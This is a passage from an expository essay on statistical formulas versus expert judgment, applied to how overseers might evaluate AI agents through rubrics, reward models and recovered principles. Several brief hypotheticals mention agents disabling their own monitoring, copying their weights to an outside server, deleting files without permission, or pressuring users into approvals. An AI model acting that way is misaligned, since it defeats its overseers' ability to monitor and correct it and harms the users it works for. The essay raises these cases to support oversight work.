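| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Weights fitted to one group of applicants usually work less well on the next. After the strictest adjustment for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though experts never did better than formulas. Neither method predicted very well. Formulas accounted for about 19% of the variation in job performance and experts for about 8%, based on the squared correlations.

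### Why adding up works

People seem to be better at noticing things than at combining what they notice. Meehl described skilled readers of case files who rated specific factors from clients' first interviews. A crude formula combining their ratings correlated at 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a new sample of 47. The same readers' overall predictions from those interviews had no validity, and the readers didn't agree with one another.

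A formula can outperform experts even when some of its items are very subjective. In 1941 Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. One item was whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and Wittman set the weights by judgment from earlier studies. By the figures in Grove and Meehl, the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45%.

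Experts are also inconsistent. They may weigh past achievements heavily for one applicant and lightly for the next, and Kuncel and colleagues note that these departures from a judge's usual habits mostly make the predictions worse. Even a formula fitted to a judge's own decisions tends to predict better than the judge. The attenuation formula shows how much inconsistency alone could reduce accuracy. If a perfectly consistent expert's predictions would correlate at 0.44 with job performance, and the reliability of her actual predictions is 0.50, the correlation falls to 0.44 × √0.50, or 0.31, which is most of the way down to the 0.28 that real experts achieved.

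The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula doesn't need good weights. An equal-weight formula puts every item on the same scale, reverses any item where a lower number is better, and adds them up. Neumann and colleagues (2021) give the example of adding a test score, a grade and an interview rating.

To see why this works, suppose the best possible formula is 2x + y, where x is a test score and y an interview rating. Both have a variance of 1, and they correlate at 0.5. The equal-weight formula is x + y. The correlation between the two totals is their covariance divided by the square root of the product of their variances:

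(2 + 1 + 3 × 0.5) / √(7 × 3) = 4.5 / 4.58 ≈ 0.98

So the two formulas rank applicants almost identically, even though one weight is half what it should be. Schuessler cites a study of 1,192 Minnesota parolees in which weighted and unweighted scores correlated at 0.92.

Equal weights also avoid the chance patterns that fitted weights pick up from a small sample. Grove and Meehl add that if the best weights at two clinics differ considerably, equal weights usually do better at either clinic than weights borrowed from the other. In the 136 studies, fitted weights still did best when there was plenty of data. Equal weights can't correct for an item that is irrelevant or points the wrong way, so somebody who knows the subject has to choose the items.

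### Broken legs

The best-known objection comes from Meehl himself. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and then the researcher learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. The 84% estimate clearly no longer holds. Formulas leave out facts like this because each is rare, but there are many such facts, and together they could affect a lot of cases.

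Grove and Meehl reply that experts must be wrong more often than right when they disagree with the formula. Experts do not outperform the formula overall, as they would if they were usually right in those cases, because the two are equally accurate whenever they agree.

This doesn't show that overriding a formula for a good reason is a mistake, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. Suppose an expert and a formula disagree on 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. In 20 of them she has spotted something like a broken leg, and she is right 16 times to the formula's four. In the other 180 she has merely been inconsistent, and she is right 81 times to the formula's 99. Overall she gets six fewer cases right than the formula, but she would get 12 more right if she overrode it only in the 20 broken-leg cases. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggested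 that experts should override a formula only when the case for it is very clear.

Experts may find it hard to improve on a formula's predictions. In one study that Meehl described, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Counsellors who knew the formula's predictions tended to make them less accurate by adjusting them, though this result was only borderline significant. Knowing the predictions did bring the weaker counsellors up to the level of the better ones.

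A broken leg is a good reason to overrule a formula because anyone can confirm the cast and everyone knows what the injury prevents. Some evidence about AI agents is similar, such as logs showing that an agent switched off its own monitoring, and an overseer shouldn't let a high average score outweigh it. The reviewer's sense that the assistant had nudged a man into writing to his brother is much less like a broken leg, since others may not see the nudge and nobody knows how often such impressions are right.

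### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to explain why their views of experts differed so much, and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is trustworthy when the environment contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and chess players meet both conditions fairly well, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead don't.

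Parole boards get poor feedback because they learn about failures years later and never learn how the people they kept in prison would have behaved. A reviewer judging an agent's values gets no feedback, so reading 10,000 conversations could make her more confident without making her more accurate. A reviewer who checks whether an agent's code works does get feedback, sometimes within minutes, so there is much more reason to trust her judgment.

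### Did Meehl rig the game?

Recht argues that formulas were almost bound to win because of the way Meehl kept score. Let S(p, y) be the score for predicting p when the outcome is y, where y is 1 if a man violates parole and 0 if he doesn't. Each predictor's result is the average score over everyone. Under Meehl's rules, men with the same data must get the same prediction. If a share q of them violate, their average score is

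q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

so the best prediction depends only on q and the scoring rule. A common rule is the Brier score, (p − y)², where lower is better. The best p is then exactly q, the group's violation rate.

In Burgess's table, 126 of the 287 men with seven to nine points violated parole. The best prediction for each of them is 44%, which gives an average Brier score of about 0.246. Suppose a psychiatrist with no insight into which of these men will violate parole instead predicts 24% for half of them and 64% for the other half. His average prediction is still 44%, but his score worsens to about 0.286. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of metric determines which procedure is best.

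The argument explains very well why inconsistency lowers accuracy, but it doesn't make the studies redundant. It identifies the best rule for people who already know the rates, while a real formula has to estimate them from past cases that may be few or out of date. An expert who could see useful facts outside the table would also beat the formula on the same average score, so we needed the studies to learn that experts with extra information rarely do.

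Recht also worries that averages matter less to the person being judged than to the institution making the decision. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. He should choose the one with one bullet, even though he will never play again. This is a good defence of using probabilities for single cases, but it does not settle whether every mistake should count the same.

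### Predicting violence

Judging whether a person will be violent is the closest human parallel to judging whether an agent is dangerous. In unstructured judgment, an evaluator looks at whatever seems relevant and gives an opinion. With an actuarial tool, the evaluator adds up scores on fixed items and looks up the total in a table of past reoffending rates, much as Burgess did. In structured professional judgment, which falls between the two, the evaluator scores a fixed list of items but then decides for herself whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high.

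The meta-analysis *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2024) combined 31 studies covering 45,673 judgments and found that total scores on risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgments did. The study was preregistered, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because it gives a favourable result. According to Palo Alto University, Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a 17% advantage for formulas on violent or criminal behaviour, slightly above their overall figure.

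Once an evaluator has scored the items, it seems to matter little whether she adds them up or gives her own final rating. Chevalier (2017) compared the two in 69 samples totalling 10,871 people, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend had received a higher score than one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.701 for the final ratings and 0.698 for the totals. Much of the benefit probably comes from making every evaluator consider the same things, and less from adding up the scores.

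An AUC of 0.70 is still weak for a safety decision. If the scores of dangerous and harmless people follow bell curves of equal width, a tool with this AUC that wrongly flags 20% of harmless people will catch about 46% of dangerous people. To catch 95% of dangerous people, it would have to flag about 82% of harmless people.

Fixed items also don't protect against bias in the ratings. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk tools. They led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The difference was larger on a psychopathy checklist, which requires a lot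 of interpretation, than on a tool that mostly counts facts such as previous convictions.

Many of the people who judge AI agents work for the companies that built them. Murrie's experts had only a brief connection with their supposed employer and still favored it. A company could reduce the problem by not telling reviewers whose model they are scoring, as Jafari and colleagues did with their psychiatrists, and by preferring items that leave less to interpretation. An outside regulator might be biased against the company, so independence from the developer isn't enough.

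### Where the parallel with AI agents breaks down

Every comparison between a formula and an expert relied on an outcome that showed which was right. The conversation about the estranged brother has no such outcome. Even if the man sends the letter and is glad he did, the assistant may have been wrong to talk him out of his doubts. The company could fit a formula to something it can measure, such as whether users return, but the formula would then predict only that. If the company used other reviewers' verdicts as the outcome, the formula would be a simple reward model with the reviewers' biases built in.

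Some of an agent's work has outcomes that can be observed later, such as code that breaks after a month or a customer reversing a payment that the agent made. For that work, a formula fitted to those outcomes is worth trying, and the record of such formulas suggests that it would predict them at least as well as an expert's overall impression.

A fitted formula is also reliable only if future cases resemble past ones. Illinois built a new parole table in 1938 from 9,000 cases. Schuessler reports that violation rates among men paroled in 1939 and 1940 were on average about 13% lower than the table predicted. The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin fixed this by updating the table every year with the latest parolees' first-year records. Developers could likewise keep updating a formula that predicts common faults, since these show up soon after a release. But a new model may differ from the last one much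 more than the prisoners of 1940 differed from those of 1930, and the faults that matter most may take longest to appear.

It may not even be clear which past cases to use. An insurer can estimate a man's chance of dying this year from his age, his heart condition or his daily walk, and each gives a different answer. Ten yes-or-no facts are enough to divide people into 1,024 classes. Grove and Meehl regard the choice of class as a real problem. Insurers have millions of customers to work with, but the overseer of a new agent might have only a handful of past cases, whether they group it with the developer's earlier models or with rival models of similar ability.

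Kuncel and colleagues are not very worried about changing conditions, because a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy unless a weight changes from positive to negative, which they say nobody has observed in hiring. Such a change is easier to imagine with AI agents. One model might ask for confirmation often because it is careful, while its successor might do so to wear users down until they approve everything.

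Using a prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, described how parole officers in Illinois received each man's predicted risk and were given the job of proving unfavourable predictions wrong. At one institution, violations ran 24.4% below what the table predicted. He credited this partly to better supervision and partly to the board's careful selection of men. He also warned against using the tables "too mechanically". Parolees at least weren't practising to raise their scores, whereas a developer can train an agent on the score meant to check it.

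Rare disasters are the hardest problem. In principle, a scoring rule can count one disaster as heavily as a million small mistakes, and Recht's argument still holds. But the formula then depends on the rate of an event that may not appear in its data. If 10,000 reviewed conversations include no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million conversations would include about 300 disasters.

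A plain sum makes this worse, because good marks can offset bad ones. A parolee with 20 of Burgess's 21 points was in the safest group whichever point he lacked. An agent could likewise earn full marks for accuracy, tone and speed, lose one point for copying its own weights to an outside server, and still pass. But a mechanical rule doesn't have to add up points. Recht's example is a tax credit, which people lose if they cross a fixed threshold. A company could decide in advance that certain acts fail an agent whatever its total.

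### Combining observations without an outcome measure

Part of the formulas' advantage doesn't require an outcome measure. Suppose the reviewer answers the same eight questions about every conversation and gives identical answers for two of them. If she passes one and fails the other because she is tired, a fixed rule would give both the same verdict. As the Brier example shows, variation unrelated to the truth increases average squared error whatever the truth is, so the company can reduce the error by removing that variation, even without knowing which conversations were bad.

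The company can't use fitted weights, but it can weight the items equally or ask several reviewers to set the weights. Grove and Meehl thought that a rule built from a clinic's pooled expert opinion would almost certainly do as well as the experts. The company would still have to trust the choice of items, because a rule, like a preference test, misses whatever its items leave out.

Her inconsistency might also be meaningful, because she may have failed one of those two conversations over something the eight questions don't cover. The company can keep that information by also asking her for an overall verdict after she answers the questions. Chevalier's results suggest that a final judgment made this way reduces accuracy only slightly, at least in predicting violence. Her verdict is useful when it differs from the total.

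If she can point to a plain fact, such as the agent deleting a file it had no permission to touch, her verdict should stand. If she can't, someone else can read the conversation without knowing her view. If several of these conversations have something in common, the company can add a question about it. Meehl wanted to know how often clinicians were right when they said a case was different, and the company could start to answer that question about her by logging her disagreements with the total. Without an outcome measure, though, it would learn only how often a second reader agrees with her.

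## Recovering a judge's standard from the judge's decisions

A company that wants a fixed rule needs items to put in it, but the reviewer can't list the ones she uses. The company could ask her better questions than "why?", or it could ignore her explanations and fit a model to her 200 verdicts. Psychologists and programmers have tried both approaches for decades.

### Asking the expert

In a think-aloud protocol, the reviewer says whatever passes through her mind as she reads a conversation, without trying to explain it. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can do this fairly accurately because they only have to voice thoughts they are already having. A 2011 review of 94 studies found that thinking aloud barely changed how well people did a task, but having to explain their thoughts did change it. So a think-aloud protocol probably disturbs her judgment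 less than writing down reasons disturbed the jam tasters'. But it can't capture anything that never becomes a conscious thought, so she may read the conversation about the estranged brother in near silence and then say "no".

Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method to interview people like the fire commanders he studied. The interviewer asks about one difficult case the expert handled, puts the events on a timeline, then goes through them again, asking what the expert noticed at each point, what she expected, and what would have changed her mind. In the early 1990s, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used this method with nurses who could often tell that a premature baby had an infection before any test confirmed it. The nurses mostly attributed this to intuition, but the interviews brought out dozens of cues, roughly a third of which were missing from the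 medical literature.

An interviewer could ask the reviewer which message first made her uneasy, and whether she would have passed the conversation if the assistant had reminded the man of his doubts. But she would be answering from memory and might reconstruct her answers in the way Nisbett and Wilson described. Doctors can check a nurse's cues against blood tests, but the company has no comparable test for the reviewer's cues.

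The psychologist George Kelly devised the repertory grid in the 1950s. An interviewer shows the reviewer three conversations and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third. She might say that in two of them the user is still making up his own mind at the end. She then rates all the other conversations on that distinction, and the interviewer moves on to another three. The grid suits her problem well because it produces the list of attributes she lacks. However, it brings out only distinctions that appear in the chosen conversations, including many that don't matter to her, and it doesn't show how she combines the ones that do.

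Programmers used methods like these in the 1970s and 1980s to build expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Getting the rules out of specialists was so slow that the programmers called it the field's bottleneck. When Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and colleagues compared techniques, think-aloud protocols took more time and yielded less than interviews or sorting tasks.

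In a 1980 experiment, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two ways of getting rules for a program that diagnoses soybean diseases. They wrote one set by interviewing a plant pathologist and had a computer derive another from about 300 diagnosed plants. On new plants, the pathologist's rules put the right disease first about 72% of the time, and the computer's rules did so more than 97% of the time. The pathologist reportedly adopted the computer's rules. So a person can be good at diagnosis and honestly explain how he does it, but still leave out much of what a program would need.

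### The lens model

Psychologists who fit models to people's decisions often use the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. It treats a judgment and the outcome it predicts as two separate functions of the same cues, meaning the pieces of information the judge has about each case. An admissions officer might have test scores and school grades as cues, and later find out how well each student did. The researcher fits one weighted sum of the cues to the officer's predictions and another to the students' results. The officer's accuracy is then

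accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Accuracy is the correlation between her predictions and the results.
- Re is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the results. It measures how predictable the outcome is.
- Rs is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts her judgments.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it is high if she weighs the cues as she should.
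- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave over: the part of her judgments that her formula can't predict and the part of the results that the best formula can't predict.

The equation follows from splitting each judgment and each result into a predicted part and a leftover part. Fitting removes any correlation between the leftovers and weighted sums of the cues, including the predicted parts. The judgments and results can therefore agree only through their predicted parts or through their leftovers, and the equation has one term for each.

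If G is 0.9, Re is 0.8, Rs is 0.7 and C is 0, the officer's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. If her formula makes the predictions instead, it applies her weights with perfect consistency, so Rs becomes 1. The second term is still zero, and accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The formula is more accurate than she is, even though it is derived only from her decisions, because fatigue and distraction don't affect it.

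If C is 0.6, the second term adds 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.26. This raises the officer's accuracy to 0.76, which is higher than her formula's. C measures valid knowledge that the model has missed. She may have read the applicants' essays, which weren't among the cues, or she may combine the cues in a way no weighted sum can express, for example by ignoring low grades if a student was ill. With the other values unchanged, she and her formula are equally accurate when C is about 0.5.

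Psychologists usually call Rs consistency, but it can also be low because the judge uses information the formula leaves out. We can't tell from her decisions alone whether she is inconsistent or using that extra information.

### How often the model wins

In *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), 29 clinical psychologists judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's judgments, without using the patients' real diagnoses, and 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Clinicians at the time believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than any sum, so the task should have favoured human judges. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the cases and compared them with the clinicians on the rest, 72% of the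 formulas were still more accurate. But the gains were small, with average accuracy rising from 0.28 to 0.31.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a meta-analysis published the following year, combined 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. Judges had an average accuracy of 0.55, and models of those judges averaged 0.64. The table shows these results beside the worked example.

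| | G | Re | Rs | C | Judge | Judge's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, no missed knowledge | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Worked example, much missed knowledge | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Goldberg's typical clinician | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average of Goldberg's 29 clinicians | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth's averages | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

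With Karelaia and Hogarth's average values, C would have to be about 0.35 for judges to match their models, and it was 0.05. So the model usually outperforms the judge. But their sample probably overstates the models' advantage. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three cues, and where a paper gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was 0. C was higher for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03), and higher when judges had to find the cues themselves than when the experimenter supplied them. The reviewer also has to find the cues herself, because the conversations she reads aren't already coded as numbers.

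*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only tasks that resembled real decisions and gave judges no feedback during the study. The models did better than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, but the average gain was only 0.07, with 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. In four weather-forecasting tasks, there was no gain. In the four tasks where the outcome was itself somebody's opinion, such as a physician's rating, the gain was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.25. These tasks are the closest to alignment, but four are too few to support much of a conclusion.

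A model can also predict outcomes more accurately than a judge without capturing how she thinks, as the equal-weight formulas in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* do. Goldberg similarly doubted that his own formulas explained how clinicians reached their judgments, although the formulas predicted those judgments well.

### Comparing a judge with an agent

The company can't calculate G, Re or C for its reviewer, because all three need an outcome. It can calculate Rs from her verdicts alone, and could use it to pick the most predictable reviewer to imitate, but when Goldberg tried this, Rs had no relationship to accuracy. Picking the clinician who agreed most with the group was safer, but gave a model only about as good as the group's average. The clinicians who agreed less with the group produced both the best models and the worst.

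The company could also use the lens model with the agent's judgments in place of the outcome. The reviewer and the agent would judge the same conversations, and G would measure how similarly they weight the cues. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the lens model this way to check whether organisations and language models weight the same cues in the same direction and to the same degree. It also cites research in which practitioners' decisions weighted cues differently from their organisation's guidelines. An agent could therefore match a company's written policy and still differ from the people who apply it, or the reverse. Like a preference test, this comparison misses any cue nobody listed and may not predict the agent's own conduct.

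### Reward models as models of judges

A reward model is also a model of judges, so these results probably apply to it in part. This is an inference, because the lens model studies used weighted sums of a few cues, while a reward model is a neural network that takes the whole text as input.

If the inference holds, a reward model should remove some of the inconsistency in human choices. Wu's experiment with swapped labels suggests that one annotator's mistake has little effect on how a model trained on thousands of other choices ranks replies. But the gain over a panel of people may be small. As the table shows, the average of Goldberg's 29 clinicians was slightly more accurate than a model fitted to that average, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The better argument for a reward model is that a panel has to read every conversation.

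A reward model won't remove a bias that its judges share. In a passage Goldberg quotes, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned in 1965 that a computer imitating people's decisions will weight a piece of information wrongly if the judges have "common misconceptions" about what it is worth. They were writing about assigning people to jobs and training, but the same logic applies to reward models.

For example, suppose that the quality of a conversation depends only on how freely the user makes his own decision, and that all reviewers also give half as much weight to a warm tone, which has nothing to do with it. If both features have a variance of 1, the correlation between the reviewers' formula and the right one is

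G = 1 / √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89

Adding reviewers and choices can bring Rs close to 1, but G stays at 0.89. A model of these reviewers would favour warm conversations more consistently than the reviewers do.

Neural networks may do better than weighted sums on C. A reward model can learn that a joke is welcome in one conversation and wrong in another, and it can use details nobody thought to list. The same flexibility lets it learn accidental patterns in its training data, and nobody can tell by reading its weights whether it has learned those patterns or the judge's standard.

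### Turning choices into readable principles

Some researchers want a model of the judge that people can read. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from constitutional AI, a method in which a language model gives feedback according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. They reverse it, starting with people's choices and looking for a short list that reproduces them. Their algorithm has five steps:

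1. Show a language model two responses and the one a person preferred, and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Repeat this for many pairs.
2. Group principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Keep one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. Have a language model apply each principle to every pair, recording which response it favours or that it isn't relevant, and compare the result with the person's choice.
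5. Discard principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, rank the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions, and keep the top few.

A language model tests the list by using it to predict choices that the algorithm hasn't seen. On a public dataset of human choices, this worked about as well as asking the same model which response was better without giving it the list. So a high score on ordinary preferences is weak evidence for the list, because the model already makes similar choices without it.

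Findeis and colleagues got around this by reversing every choice in the dataset. Without a list of principles, GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed choices. With a list recovered from 65 of them, it matched 66%. In a larger run with 324 training pairs, the figures were 34% and 61%. The lists clearly contained information about the choices, since they moved the model far from its default choices. But even with the lists, the model missed more than a third of the reversed choices, while random guessing would miss half.

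*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) presents ICAI+, a revised version of the method that drops weak principles early and rewrites middling ones after showing a model examples where they succeed and fail. Across three datasets and six language models, the recovered principles reproduced 65.5% of new choices, compared with 64.5% for the original method. The difference is smaller than the margin of error on either figure.

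Even a perfect account of the annotators' standard wouldn't predict every choice they make, because people don't always choose the same way twice. If annotators would repeat their choice on 80% of pairs, and every pair were equally hard, a perfect account would predict about 89% of single choices, so 65% still leaves a lot unexplained.

Clifford and colleagues' more important result is that a list of principles isn't a complete rule. Suppose a list favours accurate, polite and short replies, and one reply is more accurate while the other is politer and shorter. A majority vote of the principles picks the second reply, but a language model reading the list may give accuracy the most weight. With the original method's principles, these two ways of applying the list agreed on 73% of pairs, and ICAI+ raised this to 78%. Interpretations of a single principle varied too. When two models both judged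 a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed about 73% of the time on which reply it favoured, while one model repeating the task gave the same answer about 80% of the time. Some of the 65.5% therefore comes from the model that reads the list, which fills the gaps with its own preferences.

ICAI+ made majority voting nearly as accurate as the language model, at 64.6%. This may be the most useful improvement for an auditor, since anyone can recount a vote. Clifford and colleagues mention two other successors to the original method. One replaces the language model's suggestions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text into separate features, and the other has language models with different personas debate the principles.

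### Whether the text gives the reason

A principle can reproduce a choice without being the reason for it. One principle Findeis and colleagues tested was to prefer the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to 97% of pairs in two large datasets and matched about 57% of the choices there. Probably few annotators would say they want replies that are too long. They may have wanted more information, which takes more words, or length may have impressed them without their noticing, and the principle would score the same either way.

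Findeis and colleagues write that quite different lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well, and that they can't tell whether annotators used the principles. Their software shows this warning with every list it produces. Both they and Clifford and colleagues measure success by how well a list reproduces people's choices, not by whether those people accept it. So there is little evidence so far on whether judges endorse the standards recovered from their decisions.

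Asking the judges would be easy, but their agreement with a suggested reason proves little on its own. The company could set a harder test by mixing the recovered principles with rival ones that reproduce about as many of the reviewer's choices, then asking her which ones are hers.

A better test is to change the cases. To check whether length itself affects her choices, the company could write pairs of replies with the same content at different lengths and have her choose between them before she sees any principle. If she keeps picking the longer reply, length matters to her. If she doesn't, her earlier choices reflected something that tends to accompany length, such as detail. The company can then ask whether she endorses the principle it found. If she follows a principle but rejects it on reflection, it is a bias, which the company can easily delete from a written list but would struggle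 to remove from a reward model.

### Finding rubric items without a judge

Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for rubric items in the agents' work instead of in anyone's decisions. In *RubricCraft*, they give the example of a user who asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One agent enters formulas, and another calculates the totals and pastes them in. A rubric that checks only whether the totals are right gives both full marks, although the pasted totals won't update when somebody changes the numbers being added. Comparing the two attempts makes the missing item obvious, while it is hard to spot from the rubric alone.

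In RubricCraft, one or more agents attempt the task, and a language model marks each attempt on each rubric item, citing evidence. Another model then looks for differences between attempts that no item covers, items that good attempts fail, items on which every attempt gets the same mark, and items too vague to mark reliably. A third model rewrites the rubric, and the cycle repeats until the rubric passes the checks.

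Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the rubrics on 777 spreadsheets made by three AI models. They counted a spreadsheet as wrong if fewer than 80% of the relevant cells matched a reference solution, so the test used an automatic comparison instead of human verdicts. The rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong spreadsheets, while a rubric that a model had written from the task alone passed 42.6%.

That improvement came from a better rubric-writing prompt and from letting the writer see how the reference solution differed from the original spreadsheet, not from comparing attempts. The rubrics in the main test came from a single attempt per task, and they did about as well before any repair as after it. When the researchers did compare attempts from three families of models, the repairs fell mostly on different tasks. Reviewing agents examined 19 of these repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric,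 four were neutral and four made it worse. In some of the bad cases, the new rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made. Comparing attempts can't reveal a mistake they all share, much as a model of judges can't reveal a bias that every judge shares.

RubricCraft's comparisons resemble Kelly's question about three cases, except that a language model answers it. The model may be very good at listing how three replies to the man with the estranged brother differ. But the replies don't show which differences the reviewer cares about, so she would still have to choose among them. Picking from a list is probably easier for her than coming up with the differences herself.

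In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) also try to avoid that choice. They collect answers from a stronger and a weaker language model and, for each rubric item, subtract the weaker model's pass rate from the stronger model's. Their program starts from the draft rubric with the largest average difference, adds items for requirements the draft missed, and deletes any item on which the difference is below −0.10. The finished rubrics' rankings of answers agreed with those of expert-written rubrics 9% more than the best competing method's rankings did.

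This works if the stronger model's answers are better in the ways that matter, which is usually a fair assumption for medical or financial questions but a risky one for values. Suppose an item checks whether the assistant left the decision with the user. The weaker model passes it 80% of the time and the stronger one 60%, because the stronger model is more persuasive. The difference is −0.20, so the program would delete the item as misleading, even though it might be the one the reviewer had been trying to put into words.

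## Where rubrics beat overall impressions and where they fail

Once a company has found its rubric items, it still has to turn them into a verdict. It could instead skip the items and ask the reviewer which of two conversations is better. Each method has done well in some studies and badly in others, and the results depended largely on whether the better work also looked better.

### From items to a score

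Whoever builds a rubric has to decide which items to include, how to score each one, how much each counts and what total is enough to pass. Each decision can go wrong separately.

Suppose the rubric gives a conversation one point for accuracy, one for tone and two for leaving the decision with the user, and the pass mark is 75%. The conversation about the estranged brother loses the two points for the decision and fails with two out of four. A conversation whose only fault is a wrong date gets three and passes. This works because somebody included the item about the decision. Without it, the brother conversation would have got full marks.

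Now suppose the company adds six one-point items that every conversation passes, such as correct spelling. The conversations keep the same ranking, but the brother conversation now scores eight out of ten, so it passes. Items like these don't discriminate, meaning they don't separate good cases from bad ones. Overlapping items also cause trouble, because three items about politeness triple its weight even though nobody decided it matters that much.

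Weights matter less when useful items tend to rise and fall together, which is partly why equal weights did so well in research on prediction. They matter more when one item should outweigh the rest. For example, if leaving the decision with the user had been worth one point instead of two, the brother conversation and the one with the wrong date would have scored the same.

Rubric scoring goes wrong when a judge's overall impression influences the score for each item. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this in 1920 and called it a halo. Army officers had rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and the ratings correlated more strongly than Thorndike thought the real traits could. For three of the raters, the correlation between physique and intelligence ratings averaged 0.31. A rubric scored this way seems to contain several measurements but mostly repeats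 one. Halo is hard to prove in any single case because a good conversation may really be good in several ways.

Daniel Kahneman noticed the effect in his own marking of exams. If he liked a student's first essay, he gave the second one the benefit of the doubt. He switched to marking everybody's first essay before anybody's second, and found that his marks for the same student often differed. He felt less confident in the new marks but decided that the earlier consistency had been false.

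### Comparing instead of scoring

In comparative judgment, nobody has to choose items or weights. The usual way to turn the judges' choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which RLHF also uses to link a reward model's scores to people's choices. Each case has a strength, and the chance that A beats B is

strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Taking the logarithm of a strength gives the score that a reward model would use.

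Suppose 15 judges compare replies A and B, and ten prefer A. Another 15 compare B and C, and ten prefer B. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, because 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal two-thirds. The model predicts that A will beat C four times in five, although no judge has compared the two. If 12 out of 15 judges prefer A to C, a single scale describes their choices well.

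Sometimes no single scale fits the judges' choices. If ten of 15 judges prefer A to B, ten prefer B to C and ten prefer C to A, each reply wins half of its comparisons and the model gives all three the same strength. The judges then look indifferent, although they have clear preferences that form a cycle. An overseer can catch this by comparing the model's predictions with the actual choices for each pair.

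Comparisons alone can't set a pass mark, but the company can include a few conversations it has already judged barely acceptable and fail anything that ranks below them.

### Fifty-one lawyers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, tested both methods on the same legal work. For each of 30 tasks, such as drafting a reply to a court filing, they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 for excellent, good or intermediate performance on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance. For each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with a rubric written by legal experts or compared every pair. The 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

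| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments favouring the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task into one ranking of the three levels. A perfect ranking has a rank correlation of 1, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it to 0.5. The correlation of 0.908 is therefore for the pooled judgments, and single lawyers were much less accurate. Lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task 17 times on average. If each lawyer picks the better output two times in three and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 17 lawyers will be right about 92% of the time. Pooling helps rubrics less, because averaging more scores only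 brings the result closer to the rubric's own ranking, which may be wrong.

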